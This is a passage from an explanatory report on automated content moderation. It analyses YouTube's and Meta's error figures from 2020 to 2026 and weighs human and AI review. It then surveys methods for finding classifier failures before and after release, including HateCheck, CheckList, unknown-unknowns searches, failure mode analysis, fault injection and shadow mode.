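With few reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check, which would leave more violations online, or remove videos based on the software's classification alone, which would take down some harmless ones. It chose the second option, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. The table compares the first full quarter under the new arrangement with the quarter before, using figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

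| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals clearly became less accurate, but the figures don't show by how much. The 1.4% is a minimum, because few users appealed. YouTube had also deliberately lowered its standard for removal, so some of the extra errors came from that choice rather than from the absence of reviewers. In a normal quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software flagged, and many such videos were probably among the extra 5.3 million removals.

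Users appealed 2.7% of removals before the change and 2.9% after it, even though appeals had become twice as likely to succeed. A company that tracked only the appeal rate would have noticed almost no difference.

YouTube did protect creators from the worst consequence of a wrongful removal, which is losing the whole channel. Strikes can lead to that loss, and YouTube stopped issuing them for videos no person had reviewed, unless the software's confidence score was very high. The number of channels it removed stayed at about 2 million while video removals nearly doubled.

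Facebook's results varied by subject. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes the rise to better detection software in several languages. But Facebook relied on people to recognise suicide and child exploitation content and to help its software find copies. With fewer reviewers, Instagram acted on 275,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content, down from 1.3 million, and 479,400 pieces of child exploitation content, down from about a million (Rosen, 2020).

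The company also largely stopped offering appeals, which makes its error figures hard to interpret. EFF points out that Instagram restored 16,200 removals in the child exploitation category in the first quarter and 10 in the second. If reversals measured errors, the error rate would have fallen from about 1.6% to 0.002%. But on Facebook, where the company restored posts without formal appeals, restorations of supposed terrorist content rose from 199,200 to 533,000, or from 3.2% to 6.1% of the posts it had acted on.

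Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that YouTube was bringing more reviewers back by September. The software of 2020 was much weaker than today's language models, so its error rates are weak evidence of what would happen now.

### Meta's change of 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement and that the company would use fewer outside contractors, such as Accenture, to review posts (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating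 more anyway* (2026). Older classifiers already made most of Meta's removals, so the language models are replacing the people who handled the cases those classifiers left.

Meta's main argument is that its tests show the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, on average, and finding 10% more violations. For a sense of scale, take a team whose removals are 90% correct, roughly the figure that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives for all removals on Facebook. Out of 1,000 removals, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. With 10% more violations found and 13% fewer wrongful removals, the numbers become 990 and 87, so precision rises from 90% to about 92%. That is a real improvement, but one removal in 12 is still wrong. (The calculation assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, which Meta hasn't made clear.)

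Little is known about Meta's tests against experienced reviewers. Meta says it deploys a model only when it consistently beats the current methods, but it hasn't published the number of posts, the languages or the mix of violations. The role of the experienced reviewers is also unclear. If they supplied the reference labels, the 13% is how much less often the models disagreed with them than ordinary reviewers did. If the models were being compared with them, someone else must have decided which decisions were correct.

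Mistakes could also fall by 13% on average while rising on some subjects. In an early test on sexual solicitation, Meta's system caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If a second subject of equal weight had 34% more mistakes than before, the two would still average 13% fewer. Meta's own rule should prevent it from using a model on the second subject, but only if it tests that subject separately. It would also need to test each language separately.

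It's also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Yet Meta gave the same two percentages in June, July and November, when it called them the results of its "latest tests". A test of Gemini would be weak evidence of how well Muse Spark performs.

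Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned in part from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The models can still beat the average reviewer, because training on many people's decisions tends to cancel out individual lapses, though not misreadings that most reviewers share. A shrinking staff will also produce fewer new decisions to learn from when policies or slang change.

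### Warnings from inside and outside

In November, several Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the systems often remove posts that should stay up and struggle with nuance, especially outside English. One described "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Another said that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns*). An employee also said that even people with contacts at the company now find it hard to reach anyone who can fix a complicated case (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

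These employees are anonymous, some may fear for their jobs, and none gave an error rate. But they are best placed to see mistakes that don't show up in an average.

The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate of recorded takedowns rose about sixfold. But the group can only count the cases it hears about, so part of the rise may come from more people knowing where to report them. The count also doesn't separate takedowns by language models from takedowns by older tools.

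The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the change. The board's co-chairs write in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) that they hope for fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they ask Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight. Wallace reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms still disclosed little about how they test such systems.

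### Which system made the mistake?

The best-known complaints of 2026 are weaker evidence against the language models than they seem. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta accused them of fraud and flagged the accounts for deletion. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't ask for another review. Constantin, who drew on *The New York Times*, also describes Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. It restored them only when the newspaper intervened.

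Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these bans don't contradict the 13%, but they raise doubts about the appeals. Meta promised that people would have the final say on disabled accounts, yet Constantin describes the refusal Hanson received as automated. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review of appeals.

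Rodney's case also shows a kind of error that judging posts more accurately may not prevent. If the hackers posted something illegal, a classifier could have judged the post correctly and the wrong person could still have lost her account, unless somebody checked who was logged in.

On 17 October, Meta took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m. Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that the account had been using a Claude tool to read profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts, at about four times the earlier volume, and that Meta's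 network security software had wrongly flagged this as bot activity. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) counts the case among AI's errors, but according to Meta's explanation, no language model had judged anything No Kings wrote.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October, two weeks before the presidential runoff, that Meta was restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign later cited Meta's automatic translation, which had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president". The two words look similar in Portuguese, and the error was in translation rather than moderation.

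Meta blamed the restrictions on technical errors, but the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the runoff, and by early November the court hadn't decided on a fine.

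None of these cases is a documented error by one of the new language models. The evidence that those models made errors comes from unnamed employees, and the evidence that other software was at fault comes mostly from Meta, whose explanation for No Kings changed overnight. But the 13% is not an answer to the complaints either, because a test of how well a model judges posts leaves out network security, translation and the handling of appeals. That kind of surrounding software caused Discord's wrongful bans, described earlier. It also caused errors at Meta, where a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

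As a remedy, Meta promised the Brazilian court that it would bring back human reviewers to check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, which is longer than No Kings was offline.

### How a better average can do more harm

The number of mistakes is the number of decisions times the error rate. If a platform cuts its error rate by 13% but makes twice as many decisions, it makes 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 times as many mistakes. Even a 15% increase in decisions cancels the improvement. Meta hasn't said how many more decisions its language models make, but platforms tend to make more decisions when each one costs less.

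Reviewing more posts can produce more wrong decisions and still be an improvement, because leaving up a post that breaks the rules is also a mistake. Suppose a platform uses a model with an 8.7% error rate on a million reported posts that nobody had time to read. The model makes 87,000 errors. If 300,000 of the posts break the rules, leaving them all up would have meant 300,000 errors. If only 50,000 do, the platform would have made fewer errors by doing nothing. The model reduces the total only if more than 8.7% of the posts are violations, and a wrongful removal may do more or less harm than a missed violation.

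The volume of enforcement can matter much more than accuracy. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 and used automation more selectively, and its weekly enforcement mistakes then fell by more than 90%, according to *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. Even then, the summary reports at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter, or over half a million a day combined.

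The average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among users. Suppose a million users each write 20 harmless posts, a classifier wrongly removes 5% of these posts, and the platform bans anyone who loses five or more. If the errors fall at random, each user has about a 0.26% chance of being banned, so the platform bans about 2,600 people. Now suppose the classifier wrongly removes every post of one kind, and 5% of users write only that kind. The error rate is still 5%, but the platform bans all 50,000 of those users and nobody else.

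An appeal has a good chance of helping people affected by a random error, since the error probably won't recur. It won't help people affected by a consistent error if the same model decides the appeal. A human reviewer might help them, but so might a rule like YouTube's in 2020, which didn't count a removal towards a ban unless a person had checked it.

Technical faults often fall on one side, which also complicates the dispute in Brazil. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the difference in errors between the candidates undermined Meta's explanation of technical faults. But if people write "future prisoner" mainly about one candidate, software that mistranslates the phrase will favour him every time without anybody intending it. The difference therefore doesn't prove bias, though the errors can still harm the other candidate without it.

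### The case for automation

Human reviewers are often much worse than the ideal that critics of automation have in mind. They get tired and disagree with each other. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, which opposes Meta's cuts, acknowledges that moderation outside rich countries has long suffered from understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals. For a language that hardly any reviewers read, the alternative to a mediocre model may be no review at all.

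Speed matters most when the harm happens quickly. A scammer can do damage within minutes of getting someone's login details, and Meta reports that one of its new systems stops 5,000 attempts a day to steal them, which no review team had caught. Consistency also matters, because two people who post the same picture should get the same verdict. Once staff discover that a model misclassifies something, they can correct it everywhere at once, whereas they would have to retrain human reviewers one by one.

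Automation also spares reviewers from spending their days looking at violence and child abuse. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced much of this work to poorly paid people in Kenya. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who says the public disapproves when moderators are traumatised and then complains about lost jobs and accountability when software replaces them. The case for automation is strongest for the most disturbing content, much of which would be unacceptable in any context. But Facebook's experience in 2020 suggests that a few people must still review such content, because the company's software then needed them to identify new material.

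### Would a person and a model together do better?

One compromise is to let the model advise and a person decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested this arrangement on a wide range of tasks. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, a standard measure that divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

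People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment produced both outcomes with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

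Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong, while a person and the AI together got 31 wrong, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. With the birds, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

Those studies ended in June 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it might have been fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in newer experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included a test of AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people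 alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did most of the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

A better model can make people worse at their part of the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. This fits the evidence on automation bias. The review also cites the opposite problem, in which people discount the AI when it is right.

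If Meta's figures are correct, its models resemble the hotel review case, and a reviewer who approves or overrules every verdict may add errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 8.7% of posts and the reviewer on 10%, independently of each other. They disagree on about 17% of posts, and the reviewer is right in only 46% of those disagreements. If the reviewer's decision always stands, the error rate rises to 10%. If an expert who is right 97% of the time settles the disagreements instead, the error rate falls to about 1.4%. This requires a person to read every post, and the improvement is smaller when the reviewer and the model make the same errors.

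Dividing the work between people and AI is cheaper, but only three of the 106 older experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better results, though this finding is exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways. A platform that applied it would let a model decide the kinds of post on which it does better than the reviewers, and keep people for the rest and for bans and appeals.

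Meta describes its plan in similar terms, with people handling the most complex and consequential decisions. To choose which decisions to leave to people, the company needs error rates for each kind of post and each language, because an average across all posts hides those differences. It also needs enough experienced reviewers to make those decisions, and its employees say whole teams of them have disappeared.

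## How can unfamiliar failures be found before release?

A held-out test set is a random sample of data the developer already has, so it can't contain kinds of posts missing from that data. The measured error rate is therefore the same whether the classifier would get all such posts right or all of them wrong.

A random sample can also miss types of post that are rare in its source. If one post in 10,000 is of a certain type, a random sample of 3,000 posts has a 74% chance of containing none. A larger sample would help with rare types, but not with types that are missing from the source. To find failures on missing types before release, somebody has to write difficult cases, look for them elsewhere, or deliberately try to make the system fail.

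### Tests of one skill at a time

Programmers often test software by checking that particular inputs produce the right outputs, without looking at the code. In 2020, *Beyond accuracy*, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues (not the paper on error consistency with the same main title), adapted this approach to language software with a method called CheckList. The user draws up a grid in which each row is a skill, such as understanding negation, and each column is a type of test. For the simplest type, a program uses templates to generate many short sentences with obvious answers.

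Ribeiro and colleagues tested particular skills in software that rates text as positive or negative. Two research models had similar accuracy on a standard held-out test, 92.7% and 94.8%. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", one failed 84.8% of the time and the other 7.2%. Three commercial services failed at least 90% of the time. All of these models are long obsolete, but the comparison shows that models with similar average scores can differ greatly on a particular skill.

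In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, asking what moderation systems get wrong. From this they built 29 tests with 3,728 short posts. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful posts, and the other 11 contain acceptable posts that resemble them.

For example, "You're just a [slur]" is hateful, but "My boss called me a [slur], so I reported him" repeats the slur to condemn it. Philosophers call the first a use of the word and the second a mention. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites an earlier analysis that identified mentions as a source of false positives. The table shows some of HateCheck's own pairs, with the share of posts that Google's Perspective classified correctly in December 2020. Each percentage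 covers all the posts in that test, not only the example.

| Hateful example | Correct | Acceptable example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[Group] are scum." | 98.6% | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| "I think that [group] should all be killed." | 98.5% | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |
| "You are just a [slur] to me." | 66.0% | "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room." | 28.4% |

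Results on both the hateful and the non-hateful posts in a pair matter. Another commercial product, SiftNinja, correctly left up 96.2% of non-hateful posts like "No [group] deserves to die", but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught 9.0% of the hateful posts.

Current language models do much better. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four fast models from Chinese companies (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable posts, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck has been public for six years, so the newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

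MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it (15.6%). Its explanations noted that the posts contained quotations but still cited the quoted words as the problem. The older open models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) did much worse, getting between 77% and 94% of these posts wrong.

A classifier can fail a test because the test's labels don't match the platform's rules. All four of Wang and Song's models failed on the same 26 posts, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Of these, 24 were insults or threats such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels acceptable because they don't attack a protected group. A platform that bans harassment would want them flagged, so it should change those labels before using the test.

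Tests for other languages need to be adapted as well as translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests on reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues asked local experts which groups needed protection in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In the Philippines and Vietnam, for example, the experts added people living with HIV. The models that Ng and colleagues tested, all since superseded, did worst on posts that quote or refer to hate to oppose it.

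Functional tests mainly check whether a new classifier has weaknesses that are already known. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent. Their tests also leave out humour, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, and they leave out anything that depends on the rest of a conversation. Both are probably among the hardest cases for a moderator.

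### Changing what shouldn't matter

CheckList's other two types of test start with an existing text and alter it. In an invariance test, the change shouldn't affect the verdict. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, the three commercial services changed their verdicts on 6–10% of them. Replacing a place name changed 7–21% of verdicts.

A directional test checks that a change to the text moves the score only in the expected direction, or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make its score more positive, but adding negative phrases like this noticeably raised the score from Google's service in 34.6% of cases. A moderation team could similarly check that adding a threat to a post never lowers its score.

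The original texts do not need labels for these tests, because contradictory verdicts are evidence of an error whichever verdict is right. An operator can therefore run the tests on recent, unlabelled posts, including types missing from its labelled data.

Hartmann and colleagues' word swaps, described earlier, were tests of this kind. Wang and Song ran a similar test on 421 HateCheck templates, each with seven versions that differ only in the group mentioned. For each hateful template, they compared a model's errors on the version about women with its average errors on the other six. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Both had passed the ordinary test with about 96% balanced accuracy.

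The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 flagged "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as an attack on a protected group, but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women.

Röttger and colleagues kept a HateCheck template only if at least four of five annotators agreed with the label of every version. This is evidence against the objection that the swap changes the meaning. Someone might raise that objection because "I can't stand women like you" is a common way to insult one woman, while "trans people like you" draws more attention to the group.

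Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A team that edits a prompt to fix one failure should therefore rerun all its tests.

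Invariance tests can't detect a consistent error. A classifier that approves everything would pass them all, and so would one that removes a harmless post and all its altered copies.

### Paying people to find confident errors

The tests so far check skills that somebody thought to list. Another approach is to search for cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, which researchers call "unknown unknowns". A system that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers will never correct these errors, and they can make up most of a model's errors. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong verdicts.

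*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, shows why random checks find few unfamiliar failures. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, 20 are hateful and the classifier misses one. A person would have to read all 20,000 to find that miss, and would also find about 1,000 false positives.

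In 2011, the three researchers instead paid online workers to find pages that would fool a classifier. They first paid one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. This worked poorly because workers had to wait, sometimes for hours, for trusted judges to check each page. The researchers then let workers see the classifier's verdict immediately, but workers mostly sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by sending random addresses and insisting that the verdict was wrong.

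The final version of the game had separate tasks for false positives and false negatives, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The judges found that the hate speech classifier had misclassified 27% of the pages players submitted. When the researchers sampled pages evenly across confidence scores, only 9% were misclassified. For an adult content classifier, the shares were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless.

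The comparison doesn't show how much work each method took, because players could look at many pages and submit only the promising ones. The 27% also isn't an estimate of the classifier's error rate, since players were looking for errors. But many of the errors belonged to whole areas that the classifier missed, which makes them more useful to a developer than isolated errors. Players can also bring in material that the developer never collected, though they will find only what they think to look for.

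### Guided search

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that chooses cases for people to check. In the main example, the researchers trained a model to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and cats of other colours. The model learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats.

The search starts with the items that the model has confidently assigned to one category, here every image it called a cat with a confidence above 0.65. A program sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. A person checks one item from each group. After that, the program repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

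average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of checks and *n* is the number in that group. The reward is 1 for each error found, less a small charge for the person's time. The second term is large for groups that people have hardly checked, so the program doesn't abandon a group after a few unlucky draws.

Suppose people have made 100 checks and the charge is negligible. In one group, 20 checks have found 6 errors, so its value is 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98. In another, 5 checks have found no errors, so its value is 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, and the program tries that group next. If several more checks there find nothing, its value drops and the program returns to the first group. Lakkaraju and colleagues adjust the formula to allow for groups running out of items.

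In the experiment, the program spent most of its checks on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It spent fewer on white cats, which had been in the training data. It did better than checking items at random or checking those the model was least sure about.

The search works only if the errors cluster in groups that the program's features can distinguish. In three of the four datasets, the researchers ensured some clustering by removing whole groups from the training data. The search also required a lot of checking. It covered 20% of the confident verdicts, which would mean 200,000 checks for a platform with a million of them. And it can find white dogs only if the images it searches include some.

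*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. A program learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and online workers then get tasks based on those rules.

### Finding weak groups automatically

Once a team has collected errors, it can look for what they have in common. A slice is a group of items that share some property, such as sarcastic posts. Slice discovery programs group similar items on which a model often fails, and a person then tries to describe each group in words.

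A person's description of where a model fails can be wrong even when it fits the examples. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs in which a model had often missed an object. They then tested whether the model also did poorly on other photographs that matched each person's description. The descriptions were right more often when two leading programs for finding such groups had selected the photographs than when the photographs were a random set of errors. But a description that fitted more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently.

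Even when a slice consists mostly of stop signs in snow, the model may recognise most such signs, because the program selected the ones the model missed. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and recommends collecting every example that fits the description before testing the description.

Testing many properties can also produce false alarms by chance. If an auditor tests 41 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 88%. To guard against this, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) compares a model's error rates on items with and without a property, then shuffles the property's labels at random to see how large a difference can arise by chance. A property that passes this check must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points on a second set of examples.

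In trials with 41 properties, 115 examples and no real pattern, the check still reported at least one false finding 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a standard statistical correction that used the same second set. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, it also missed a real difference of 15 percentage points more than 90% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for the check to find it 80% of the time. A small audit that finds no weak groups is therefore little evidence that there are none.

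Newer programs also try to explain the slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts recognisable features and then combines them into a verdict. This lets it separate slices where the model misreads a feature from slices where it reads every feature correctly but has rarely seen the combination, but it requires training an extra model. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these programs, because nobody knows all of a model's real weaknesses.

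Some work described as slice discovery starts with groups that people have already named. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise comments in a given slice of a toxicity dataset. With labels for 250 of about 12,500 examples, the program was right 85.8% of the time on one difficult slice. That would help a team that has noticed a few similar errors find the rest, but the result doesn't show that the program can find an unknown weakness.

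### Tests written by language models

Language models can write thousands of test posts quickly. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses GPT-3.5 to write posts for HateCheck's tests and a second model to check whether the posts fit. The posts are new, but they test only skills already on HateCheck's list, with the spelling tests left out.

Some of the posts also don't test the intended skill. Ng and colleagues used a language model to write 19,802 posts in four Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers checked 100 in each. Between 80% and 91% had the right label, depending on the language, but only 47% of the Indonesian posts and 70% of the Thai ones tested the skill they were meant to. They also report that 72% of the Indonesian posts met all the quality criteria, including this one, which is hard to reconcile with the 47%. The model was fairly small, and they chose it partly because it refused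 fewer requests to write hateful text. A current model would probably follow the instructions better if it didn't refuse.

Test posts that lack the feature being tested can hide a classifier's weakness. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 20% of posts that quote hate and 90% of ordinary posts. If only 47% of the posts in a "quoted hate" test quote hate and the rest are ordinary, its measured accuracy will be about 57%. A developer might then conclude that quotations are a moderate problem, even though the classifier mislabels 80% of them.

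Language models may be more useful for exploring a known failure. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool that generates cases similar to a failure while the user revises the prompt. In its user study, people worked on a policy that allowed criticism but not personal attacks. A person should still write or choose some of the cases, because a language model may miss the same problems as the classifier being tested.

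### Listing how each part could fail

None of these methods would have caught the bug behind Discord's wrongful bans, because they test only verdicts. Engineers who design aircraft and other complex machines use failure mode and effects analysis. For each component, they write down how it could fail, what would happen if it did, and how anyone would notice.

The table does this for an invented system that compares uploaded images with a database of banned ones. The system automatically bans the uploader's account after an exact match. After a looser match, it pauses the user's uploads until a reviewer decides whether to ban or clear the account.

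| Component | Possible failure | Effect | How somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Somebody adds a harmless picture | Everyone who posts it gets banned | One entry suddenly produces many matches |
| Matching program | It confuses simple patterns | Harmless pictures fill the review queue | Reviewers clear far more matches than usual |
| Matching server | It stops responding | Images go up unchecked | The number of images without a result rises |
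| Account controls | They ban instead of pausing | Users lose accounts before any review | Bans exceed exact matches plus confirmed ones |
| Review queue | It loses a case | The user's uploads stay paused | Paused accounts outnumber open cases |
| Reversal | Clearing an image doesn't lift a ban | Innocent users stay banned | A daily search finds bans over cleared images |
| Appeals | Banned users can't log in to appeal | Wrongful bans go unreported | Appeals fall while bans don't |

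If the team can't fill in the last column, it needs to build an alarm. Teams often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three numbers to decide what to fix first. A broken reversal might score 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 and a matching error 3 × 7 × 2 = 42. The ratings are guesses, so the product is only a rough guide.

Teams can draw up similar tables for training data. Ye and colleagues list warning signs at TikTok, with the likely cause and remedy for each.

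A table like this covers only failures that somebody thought of, and usually lists them separately. But failures can combine, as the wrongful bans and the failed reversals did at Discord.

### Breaking the system on purpose

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately to see how the rest of the system responds. For the invented image-matching system, a team could test the whole path on a separate copy of the software:

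1. Add a harmless picture to the test database and upload a slightly altered copy from a test account. Check that the system pauses uploads but doesn't ban the account.
2. Have a reviewer clear the picture. Check that uploads work again and that no penalty remains on the account.
3. Upload another altered copy, and ban the account by hand before a reviewer clears it. Check that the user can log in again and that all posts and contacts are back.
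4. Repeat the process with one part broken at a time, for example with the queue stopped or the reviewer's decision arriving twice.

The third step matters most, because a reversal that works after a pause may not work after a ban. A team that tests only the intended path would miss this failure, since that path doesn't include a wrongful ban.

Some parts are hard to test this way. If the real system reports users to the authorities, the copy has to send its reports to a dummy address, which leaves the real connection untested. The team also has to repeat the tests after every software update, because a change to one part can break another.

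### What a clean result proves

Suppose a classifier makes no errors in *n* independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large *n*, it is

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a classifier makes no errors in 3,000 tests, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. At 10 million decisions a day, that still allows 10,000 errors a day. Lowering the limit to 100 a day would take 300,000 tests without an error. A single error in those tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 / 300,000, or roughly 160 errors a day.

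The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and tests made from templates aren't. Wang and Song's 421 templates produce 2,947 posts, seven from each template. If all seven versions of a template always pass or fail together, there are only 421 independent tests, and a perfect score would imply an upper limit of 0.7% on the error rate instead of 0.1%. Repeating the same fault injection 3,000 times adds even less information, because ordinary software will usually do the same thing each time.

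The tests must also resemble real use, because the limit on the error rate applies only to the kind of material tested. A perfect score on HateCheck would put no limit on the error rate for real posts, which include sarcasm, pictures and slang that HateCheck lacks. Random posts from a trial run on live traffic come closest to real use, but only until the traffic changes.

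## How can failures be caught after release?

A new classifier can first run in shadow mode, scoring live posts while the old system keeps making the decisions. This tests it on real sarcasm, new slang and damaged files without its mistakes removing anyone's posts. Developers can see how many posts it would remove, how often it returns no valid score and whether it is fast enough.

Shadow mode also lets experts compare the two systems by reviewing fewer posts. If the only verdicts are "remove" and "keep", the systems are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the posts where they disagree. Say they disagree on 2% of posts, and experts who review 500 of these at random side with the new classifier on 300. Its error rate is then about 0.4 percentage points lower than the old system's ((300 − 200) / 500 × 2%), give or take 0.17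 points. This comparison doesn't detect mistakes that both systems make.

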